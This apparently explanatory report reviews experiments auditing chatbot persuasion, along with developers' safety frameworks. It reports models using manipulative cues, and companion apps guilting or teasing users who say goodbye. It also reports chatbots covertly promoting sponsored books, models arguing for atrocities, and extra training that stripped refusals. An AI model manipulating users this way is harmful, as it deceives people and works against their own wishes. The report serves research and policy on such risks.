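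Simulated users may also distort measurements of propensity. The model that Akbulut and colleagues tested used manipulative cues more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the two groups behaved differently in conversation. The crisis test VERA-MH has a similar weakness.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) took people's existing conversations with a chatbot and generated new replies under an instruction to persuade. They then counted how many of the new replies included a persuasive message. This method uses what real users wrote, but it can't show how those users would have answered the new replies.

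### A randomised experiment

Researchers who want to measure efficacy need real people. The usual method is a randomised experiment:

1. **Recruit participants.** Most studies use a paid survey site such as Prolific. A short writing task can screen out people who won't take part seriously.
2. **Record their opinions.** Participants typically rate their agreement with a few statements from 0 to 100, and the researchers average the answers.
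3. **Assign them at random.** Some talk to a chatbot that has instructions to argue for a particular view, and the others form the control group.
4. **Hold the conversations.** In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, participants could stop after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.
5. **Repeat the questions.** Participants rate the same statements again.
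6. **Offer a real choice.** They might decide whether to sign a petition or give away part of their pay.
7. **Explain and follow up.** The researchers tell participants what the experiment was about, then repeat the questions weeks or months later.

Because the assignment is random, a later difference between the groups most likely comes from the conversation.

Measuring real choices matters because participants can easily move an opinion slider to please the researchers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) counted signatures on a real petition. Participants who agreed to sign had to open another website, enter their name and email address, and accept updates from the campaign. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions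 most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, so an audit of opinions alone may be misleading about behaviour.

Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a seemingly real choice to donate some of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a charity that the researchers had invented. Participants couldn't leave the browser window to look it up, and they learned the truth afterwards. This still tests whether people will give up money, as long as they believe the story. But a small donation or a signature commits people to little, so persuading someone to give one doesn't show that a chatbot could persuade them to stop taking their medicine.

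### Calculating the effect

If *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the average opinions in the treated group before and after the conversation, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the averages in the control group, then:

effect = (*T*₂ − *T*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

Suppose agreement with a policy rises from 40 to 52 in the treated group and from 41 to 43 in the control group. The effect is 12 − 2 = 10 points, because the control group's two-point rise has some other cause, such as having thought about the question twice.

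An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved by ten, or that one person in five moved by fifty and the rest didn't move. Akbulut and colleagues therefore report separately how many people switched to the model's side and how many became surer of a view they already held. They give the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from the control group. If 30% of people switch after talking to the chatbot and 20% switch in the control group, the odds are 30 to 70 and 20 to 80, and the odds ratio is about 1.7.

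People who leave early can also bias the result. If the chatbot annoys the people who disagree with it most so much that they quit before the final questions, those who remain will seem more persuaded than the whole group was. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, fewer than 4% of participants left early. The researchers repeated the analysis assuming that none of these people had changed their minds, and reached the same conclusions.

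### How many people does an audit need?

Opinions vary so much that a small effect can easily disappear in the noise. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the standard formula for the number of people in each group:

*n* = 2σ²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest effect the researchers want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread. *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on how much risk of error the researchers accept. They often choose 5% significance and 80% power. At 5% significance, they have a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. At 80% power, they have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ if it exists. With these choices, *z*₁ = 1.96 and *z*₂ = 0.84.

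To detect an effect of 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, researchers need 2 × 25² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 2², or about 2,450 people per group. To detect a 1-point effect, they would need four times as many, or about 9,800 per group.

Recording opinions beforehand makes a much smaller study possible. Much of the spread in the final answers comes from differences that existed at the start, which researchers can remove statistically. If ρ is the correlation between people's first and final answers, the required number of people is multiplied by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.8, this factor is 0.36, and about 880 people per group are enough. Subtracting each person's first answer from their last, as in the effect formula, would require slightly more, about 980 per group.

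Walters and colleagues warn that a study will be too small if its designers assume too high a correlation between people's first and later answers. They found that this correlation averaged only 0.5 for patients' answers about their health in 20 medical trials. If it were also 0.5 in the persuasion study, the study would need about 1,840 people per group. With 880 per group, it would have only about an even chance of detecting the effect.

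Opinions recorded minutes apart probably correlate more strongly than symptoms recorded months apart, so assuming a correlation of 0.8 may be reasonable for the main experiment. It's riskier for the follow-up, because correlations tend to fall with time. If only 1 point of the effect remains after some weeks and the correlation is 0.5, the researchers would need answers from about 7,400 people per group. If only half of the participants reply, the study would have to start with nearly 15,000 per group. A smaller follow-up might find no effect even if one remains.

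### What is the chatbot compared with?

The same conversation can seem very persuasive or hardly persuasive at all, depending on the control. Suppose that agreement rises by 12 points on average after a conversation with a persuasive chatbot. With invented figures for four possible control groups, the result might look like this:

| Control group | Average rise in the control group | Effect of the chatbot | What the effect measures |
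|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 1 | 11 | Talking to the chatbot instead of doing nothing |
| Chat about a neutral topic | 2 | 10 | The persuasion itself, apart from the experience of chatting |
| Static text | 8 | 4 | The advantage of a conversation over reading |
| Human persuader | 9 | 3 | The advantage over that particular group of people |

The simplest control group has no conversation, but the measured result then includes any effect a friendly chat has on people's mood or attention. In their experiments on petitions, Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by having the control group talk with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic.

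Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group static text cards that favoured one side, so the measured effect is whatever the chatbot adds to one-sided reading. An odds ratio of 1 would show that the chatbot was about as persuasive as the cards, not that it was harmless. More convincing cards also make the chatbot's effect look smaller. In the health experiments, the cards supposedly reported the views of focus groups and were unusually convincing, which may be one reason why the chatbot seemed less effective there than in finance or politics.

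When a chatbot is compared with a human persuader, the result depends on who that person is and how well the rules suit them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited members of the public, the best performers in an online persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The last three groups could win prizes of up to £1,000 and had days or weeks to prepare. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and a friend or family doctor might do better.

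Text chat also favours the AI, which wrote replies of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers therefore added a version of the AI that had to match the debaters' length and pace. Comparing the two versions shows how much of the AI's advantage depends on how fast and how much it writes. The researchers also included a neutral chat so they could measure how far the AI and the humans each changed opinions, as well as the gap between them.

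The best control depends on the decision being made. A regulator worried that propagandists will replace hired writers with chatbots needs a comparison with human persuaders. A developer that wants to know how far its chatbot could move opinion in total needs a comparison with a neutral chat, because the gap between the chatbot and a skilled campaigner could be small even if both are very persuasive.

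### Paid conversations and ordinary use

In most of these experiments, researchers pay people to talk with a chatbot that is trying to persuade them. The results therefore measure the effect only on people who have such a conversation. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points but only one user in twenty has one, the average shift across all users is half a point.

Velez and colleagues designed an experiment to include this missing step. They built a chatbot, let people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, they instructed the chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction, but at the end one of them had a single, openly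 persuasive conversation about basic income. This let the researchers compare the usual kind of experiment with something closer to everyday use, on the same issue and with people from the same pool.

The main comparison includes everyone in the first group, even people the chatbot never raised the subject with. Leaving them out would undo the benefit of random assignment, because people who often ask a chatbot about jobs and money may differ from those who don't.

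Even this experiment probably overstates how often basic income would come up in ordinary use. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade, so they added both economic news and suggested questions about money to every group's version of the app.

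## What have tests of chatbot persuasion found?

In paid experiments, chatbots usually change people's opinions and sometimes change what they do with small sums of money. The size of the effect depends heavily on the topic, the model's instructions and what the researchers compare the chatbot with.

### Policy, finance and health

Google DeepMind's audit, published in March 2026, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could influence people more than one-sided information cards do, and whether manipulative techniques helped. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants considered a public policy, such as live facial recognition for the police, divided an imaginary sum between a safer fund and a riskier one, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third read the cards. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal.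 In half of these conversations, the model was also told to use manipulative techniques.

The shares below come from the published counts. The first three rows include only people who initially disagreed with the side the model or cards favoured. In the last three, depending on the row, participants could donate part of a bonus, stake a small extra bonus on their chosen investment, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

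| Outcome | Model told to manipulate | Model given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Switched funds | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Switched supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Donated to a cause | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Staked the extra bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On policy and finance, both versions of the model changed far more people's minds than the cards did. On health, only the version with manipulative instructions beat the cards. The effect on money was clear only in finance, and the small differences in donations and supplement trials could be due to chance. In DeepMind's summary of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) concludes that success in one domain doesn't predict success in another.

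Finance looks like the most dangerous domain by odds ratio mostly because its cards were very weak. For strengthening a preference that people already had, the manipulative chatbot's odds ratio was 4.8 in finance, 1.5 in policy and 1.0 in health. The chatbot strengthened preferences in 49% of cases in finance, 56% in policy and 59% in health. The cards did so for only 17% of readers in finance, compared with 47% in policy and 58% in health.

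Participants in the health experiments also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, which would make the conversation duller.

Results differed more between India and the other two countries than between Britain and the US. Indian participants' results differed significantly from those of British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American results differed in only five of 12. In the policy and health experiments, Indians were more willing to sign petitions, seek advice or give up money, even though fewer of them ended up with a stronger belief. However, these comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards. Indian participants may have been more willing to donate regardless of what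 they had read or heard. The study doesn't separately estimate the chatbot's effect in each country, so it can't show where Gemini was most persuasive.

### More manipulation, little more persuasion

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when its instructions called for such cues, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Yet the two versions got similar shares of people to switch, 49% and 46%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

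Some cues seemed to backfire. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to in those where it maligned another group or cast doubt on sources around them, such as the news media. None of the cues was significantly associated with what people did. These are only correlations, though. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

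The software that counted the cues was also unreliable in difficult cases. It correctly labelled about 95% of clear examples but agreed with human labellers on only 57% of a deliberately hard set. Errors like these can hide a real link between manipulation and persuasion.

Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy experiments. In health, the share of people who switched was 14 percentage points higher with the version told to manipulate than with the other version, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference may not come from the cues, because the other version was told not to deceive anyone.

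The model produced far fewer cues when the researchers told it to help simulated participants reach their own decision, with 1.9% of its replies containing one. When it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, 22.3% of its replies to simulated participants contained a cue.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive?

DeepMind tested one model. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their 2025 study in *Science*, compared 19 to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. They had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss one or more of 707 political issues with a model. The average version moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. These were the gains from changing one thing at a time:

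| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |
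| Training on earlier successful conversations | 0.3 (may be chance) |

The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each draft reply would change the user's mind, and the chatbot sent the draft with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without access to the largest models or the restrictions that a commercial developer might impose.

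Training on successful conversations worked better in a later experiment. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that training a misaligned model on persuasive data increased attitude change by 0.3 standard deviations. Further training on preferences between replies had no additional effect. That comparison involved only about 340 people and the researchers hadn't preregistered it, so Hackenburg and colleagues' null result is stronger evidence. The two experiments also used different models and data, and the method may suit some models better than others.

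The small gain from personal information is surprising, given how much people worry about tailored political messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But Hackenburg and colleagues' models had only details such as a person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, so the result may not apply to a companion chatbot that someone has confided in for a year.

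Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The second study had a much larger sample, so it was better able to detect differences of a few points.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The most persuasive chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' study made many factual claims in their messages. Each additional claim was associated with a persuasive effect about 0.3 points larger. When chatbots made more claims, a smaller share of those claims tended to be accurate.

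Overall, the fact-checking software rated 81% of claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was more persuasive than the August 2024 version but 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, whereas the average chatbot made fewer than six, 16% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average chatbot.

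The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it produced slightly more inaccurate claims but wasn't more persuasive. More likely, a model that keeps adding supporting facts runs out of good ones and gives inaccurate ones, which still mislead the participant.

A month after the short conversation, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. A person who had moved ten points would typically still be about four points from where they started. The follow-up did not cover every model in the study.

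### Campaign adverts and elections

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested whether newer chatbots persuade people better than the adverts campaigns already use. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first experiment, some participants talked to a chatbot about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college fees. Others watched either a 30-to-60-second campaign-style video or a video unrelated to politics.

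Compared with the unrelated video, the chatbots increased the share of people who supported the policy by 20 percentage points, and the campaign-style video increased it by 13.5. These figures are changes in the share of supporters, not in scores on an opinion scale, so they aren't directly comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' results. The chatbots also did better on the minimum wage, but a technical fault left the advert blank, so the researchers estimated its effect from an earlier study.

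Claude models were the most persuasive across the two experiments and Grok the least, though Grok was still more persuasive than the advert. The instruction to use facts and evidence, which had worked very well for Hackenburg and colleagues, made no overall difference in the first experiment. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13 and changed the other three models' effects by less than two points. An auditor who tests a model with only one set of instructions may therefore underestimate how persuasive it can be.

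The comparison favours the chatbot in one respect, because it wrote more than 600 words over seven turns in a typical conversation, while the video lasted a minute at most. A campaign can show a short advert to millions of people who would never agree to discuss politics with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the conversation or video, so their results don't show which effect lasts longer.

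Views of presidential candidates seem harder to change than views on policy issues. For *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about six minutes of conversation moved American participants by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. That shift is small compared with those on policy issues but larger than researchers usually find for video adverts.

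*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the chatbots in the election experiments also made inaccurate claims, especially in support of right-wing positions, even when instructed to be truthful. A campaign might therefore spread falsehoods unintentionally. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign.

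The best evidence on more ordinary use is less alarming. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, slipping arguments about basic income into everyday conversations had little effect on people's views.

### Sponsored books

Shopping gives a chatbot a more natural chance to persuade, because the user has asked for a recommendation. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

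| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly detected the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 41% | 10% |

The last column is an average score, which gave people partial credit if only some of the books they named were sponsored.

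Putting sponsored books first had little effect in either format, so the difference came from the persuasion rather than the chat format. The model rarely invented facts about the books. It wrote longer, warmer and more personal descriptions of the sponsored ones and attached warnings to the others. The warnings were a better predictor than the praise of whether someone chose a sponsored book. A fact-checker would miss most of this, because every sentence about an unsponsored book could be true.

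Salvi and colleagues conclude that "Sponsored" labels aren't enough to protect buyers. More than half of the participants who saw the labels still chose a sponsored book, which supports that conclusion. But the study doesn't show that labels have no effect, because it was designed to detect differences of about ten points and could easily have missed a real reduction of five or six. The researchers also tested the unlabelled version in January 2026 and the labelled version in February, on separately recruited people.

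To find out how much people valued their choice, the researchers offered them $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the people the chatbot persuaded were genuinely convinced. That seems too generous, since most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost about $7 on average. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them.

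Participants paid nothing for the book they chose, so people might resist more when spending $500 of their own money on a phone. On the other hand, the sponsored books were picked at random, and a real seller would promote products that suit the customer.

### Arguing for extreme harms

In 2025, Kowal and colleagues ran APE, FAR.AI's test of attempts to persuade, on twelve models. The most harmful topics included mass murder, torture, human trafficking and sexual abuse of children. GPT-4o tried to persuade a simulated user on 59 of 100 such topics, but refused every time the researchers asked it to help directly with the same acts. Its safety training had evidently covered requests for help much better than requests to persuade someone else to commit a crime.

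Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion on about 30% of these topics, while some models, such as OpenAI's o3, refused nearly all of them. Refusals were also easy to remove. After the researchers gave GPT-4o extra training designed to defeat its safeguards, it attempted persuasion on at least 93% of topics in every harmful category.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in February on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on the most harmful topics, which shows that developers can prevent this behaviour. Both still argued for most conspiracy theories. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, while its predecessor had complied with only about 35%.

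Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of the harmful topics when set to reason briefly and on about 25% when set to reason at length. Softer instructions, which left out the sentences telling it to persuade as if its life depended on it and calling the exercise research, reduced the rate to 75%. Even 25% is a bad result for requests of this kind.

All three companies have since replaced these models, and comparable results for the successors are hard to find. The old results are a poor guide to the new models, because attempt rates for Google's Pro models rose and fell between releases with no clear trend, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash did much better than Gemini 3 Pro.

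### When the user says goodbye

In most of these experiments, researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what companion apps do without that instruction. They had GPT-4o play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, and collected 200 replies from each of six apps. Two of the researchers checked the replies for emotional manipulation.

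On average, 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot claimed that it would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and produced no manipulative replies, so a companion chatbot doesn't have to behave this way.

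The replies came from the real apps, but the users were artificial. In three other datasets, De Freitas and colleagues found that real people said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations. At those rates, manipulative replies to goodbyes would appear in about 4% to 9% of conversations. They would be more common in long conversations, where people say goodbye more often, so the most attached users would probably see them most.

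To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. A control group received an ordinary farewell and stayed for another 16 seconds on average. All five manipulative replies kept people longer. The most effective was a teaser in which the chatbot said it wanted to say one more thing. It kept people for 98 seconds and raised the average number of further messages from 0.2 to 3.6. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as a 14-fold boost in engagement, which is accurate enough but sounds more dramatic than the roughly 80 extra seconds people stayed.

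The teaser kept people talking by making them curious, while the other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to reply. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, even when the chatbot had just pretended to grab their arm.

In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would quit the app or criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid the crudest tactics. Market pressure is much less likely to eliminate the teaser, which drew few complaints and kept people on the app longest.

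The companies may not have designed this behaviour. A model could have learned clingy goodbyes from romantic fiction, and users create the characters on some of the apps. Either way, an operator can test for the problem and fix it.

### Persuasion that helps

Chatbots can use the same abilities to lead people towards the truth. Kowal and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The reduction lasted, according to the paper's title, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Kowal and colleagues also cite studies in which AI increased people's willingness to get vaccinated or their concern about climate change.

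Hackenburg and colleagues' results give some reason to think that a chatbot can persuade people honestly. Making factual claims was its most effective method, and making up information gave it no advantage. Training on successful conversations increased the share of accurate claims by about five percentage points without making the models less persuasive. Elsewhere in the study, however, greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy.

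Most of the models FAR.AI tested in 2025 would try to argue people into conspiracy theories. A model that can argue people out of a conspiracy theory may also be able to argue them into one, but restricting all persuasion would make chatbots less useful to someone who believes that a vaccine contains a tracking chip.

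## When is a chatbot too persuasive to release?

An audit protects people only if someone acts on its result. The mildest response is to release the model and monitor its use, for instance by looking for accounts that use it to spread propaganda. The developer can also restrict certain uses. OpenAI prohibits political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, according to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A third option is to retrain the model, which is probably why newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost never argue for atrocities, whereas some older ones did. The developer can also withhold the model until it has fixed the problem.

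The right response depends on what the audit found. Retraining can remove a bad behavior, such as pleading with users who say goodbye, but training a model to argue less well might also make it worse at explaining things. A ban on campaigning doesn't stop a companion chatbot from flattering lonely people. Monitoring works only while the model runs on computers the developer controls, so a company that offers a model for download has to decide what to do before releasing it.

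Developers sometimes pause work over dangers other than persuasion. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training. OpenAI paused after a security incident and early evidence that a new model might reach the highest cybersecurity level in its safety framework. A persuasion test couldn't trigger the framework's safeguards in the same way, because OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under it.

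### What developers have committed to

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for what it will do if a model becomes dangerous in a particular way. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps it as an "exploratory" category. A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so add to the risk of severe, large-scale harm. The comparison is with a world without generative AI. The process works like this:

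1. Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model before its first general release. It sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level, to leave a safety margin.
2. If the model crosses the alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response.
3. If the model reaches the critical level, the company adds safeguards, which may include more safety training, monitoring and checks on who is using the model. It also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
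4. An internal body decides whether to accept that argument. The model can't go on general release unless it does.

These rules leave Google DeepMind a lot of discretion. The critical level is not defined by a number, and if the company thinks a model that crossed the alert threshold is still far from the critical level, it may raise the threshold. It may also consider that competitors offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. This could justify releasing many highly persuasive models, because several companies' models are already very effective at persuasion. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

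The critical level also covers only misuse, in which people use the model to cause harm. A companion app that makes users feel guilty about leaving would probably fall outside it.

Neither Gemini 3 Pro nor its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, seems to have crossed the alert threshold for manipulation. ConductAtlas's third-party summary of the Gemini 3.1 Pro documentation mentions an earlier alert for cyberattacks, and continuing safeguards for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Yet Gemini 3 Pro was far better than one-sided information cards at changing people's minds about policy and investments. That was evidently still acceptable, and the framework doesn't specify how much more persuasive a model would have to be to become unacceptable.

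OpenAI originally rated its models' persuasion risk too, on a scale from "low" to "critical". In 2024, GPT-4o narrowly reached "medium" for text but was rated "low" for voice, according to The Siasat Daily's *Latest AI model poses 'medium risk' for political persuasion via text*. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, by which time several recent models had reached "medium" (Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025)).

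OpenAI gave two main reasons. First, the framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a manipulated election might cause neither. Second, the framework requires the harm to be immediate or impossible to undo, and harm from persuasion usually builds up slowly. Google DeepMind also expects this harm to be slow, but concludes only that the model needs less costly protection against theft.

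OpenAI's other reason was that many of the risks need society-wide solutions, such as records of where content came from. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. But OpenAI could have kept studying persuasion within the framework, which has a list of "research categories" for dangers that don't meet its criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to that list in the same revision but left persuasion off it.

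The topic of manipulation reappeared in May 2026 in a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet new laws in California and the EU. OpenAI defines tiers of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It says its approach is at an early stage, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

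Monitoring for misuse can work against propaganda campaigns, because they need accounts and investigators can notice accounts that behave strangely. But if a chatbot nudged millions of ordinary users in the same direction, no single account would look unusual, so monitoring would miss it. An experiment might detect the effect.

OpenAI tests some related behaviour before release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor on difficult conversations about emotional reliance with users under 18. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework but didn't mention persuasion.

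Anthropic has tested whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test introduced with Claude Mythos Preview, describes a simulated social network with moderators and opponents. In one scenario, the model tries to discourage people from voting by imitating a grassroots movement. Anthropic used a version of the model with less safety training, so that refusals wouldn't hide what it could do. The test can show whether a model can organise a campaign, but not how many real voters would believe it. It is less clear what result would lead Anthropic to withhold a model.

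Elon Musk's company xAI also tests for manipulation. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses manipulation as a "dual-use" capability, along with cyberattacks and weapons.

### Why a limit is hard to set

A very small effect can matter if enough people are exposed to it. Suppose 10 million of a country's 40 million voters ask the same chatbot about an election, and it persuades a net 1% of them to switch from one candidate to the other. Each of those 100,000 switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 200,000 votes, or half a percentage point, which could decide a close election.

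An ordinary audit would probably miss this. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a one-point difference in support between two groups takes about 39,000 people per group if support is near 50%. The total is slightly more than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited to compare 19 models. Asking people beforehand how they plan to vote would reduce the number, but the study would still be large. Akbulut and colleagues use low-stakes choices in their experiments partly because minor harms to individuals can add up to a serious harm to society.

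A chatbot's wide reach is dangerous mainly when it pushes users in the same direction. If it helped each user argue for what they already believed, many of the effects on the election would cancel out, although people might become more stubborn. An auditor should therefore also test whether a chatbot favours one side when nobody has told it to.

A cap on persuasiveness would also have drawbacks, because the same ability that might swing an election can be used to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory. A developer can block the most dangerous help with biological weapons while inconveniencing relatively few people. Limiting persuasion would affect more people, because persuading is part of what a good teacher or doctor does.

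A developer can count and limit a model's manipulative techniques without recruiting anyone, but the count can't replace experiments with people. Akbulut and colleagues point out that it could help predict a model's impact before release if the techniques were strongly linked to changes in belief or behaviour, but they found no consistent link in their own experiments. The count is still useful to a developer that considers manipulation wrong in itself.

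### Three possible standards

One possible standard is to bar the release of any chatbot that is **more persuasive than a human**. This is easy to understand, but AI has already beaten champion debaters and professional fundraisers in text conversations. Applied strictly, the standard might keep many current models off the market, even for people who only want help with a spreadsheet. It could also let a dangerous model through, because a chatbot slightly less persuasive than a professional campaigner can talk to a million people at once. Instead of barring release, exceeding human performance should prompt the developer to test more carefully what the model does with that ability.

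**Persuasive through falsehood.** An auditor can check factual claims, and almost nobody would defend a chatbot that misleads people. All models make some mistakes, so the standard has to separate ordinary errors from those that come with persuasion. A developer could have the model explain a subject neutrally, then argue for one side, and compare the accuracy of the two. If the model is much less accurate when it argues, it needs retraining. But a chatbot can also mislead with true statements, for example by mentioning the drawbacks of every book except the sponsored ones.

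A chatbot could be judged too persuasive if it **persuades users against their own interests**. This standard comes closest to describing what is wrong with the worst cases, and it allows a chatbot to argue forcefully for giving up smoking. It is also the hardest to measure, because someone has to decide what the user's interests are. Sometimes the user has already said what they want. A person who types "goodbye" wants to leave, and a chatbot that pretends to be hurt is working against that wish. For purchases, an auditor could tell buyers what the chatbot was trying to do and ask whether they still want the product. In the experiment with sponsored books, this changed few people's minds, but some people may defend a choice because they have already made it. In politics, there is often no neutral way to say which opinion serves a voter best.

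The standard also needs to include harm to people other than the user. If a chatbot persuades a man to harass his neighbour, the neighbour is harmed even though the man may be satisfied with the chatbot.

For most products, combining the last two standards looks best. A developer could set firm limits on inaccurate persuasion and on working against a user's stated wishes, because it can test both. Harder questions about interests would still need human judgement, preferably from people who don't profit from the answer.

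### Why laboratory results may not carry over

King warns that behaviour in Google DeepMind's experiments doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside them. Some experimental conditions make chatbots look more persuasive than they are in ordinary use. Paid participants have a reason to read the replies, and Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges, while an ordinary user can stop reading after one. When Velez and colleagues inserted arguments into everyday chats over eight weeks, the arguments had little effect.

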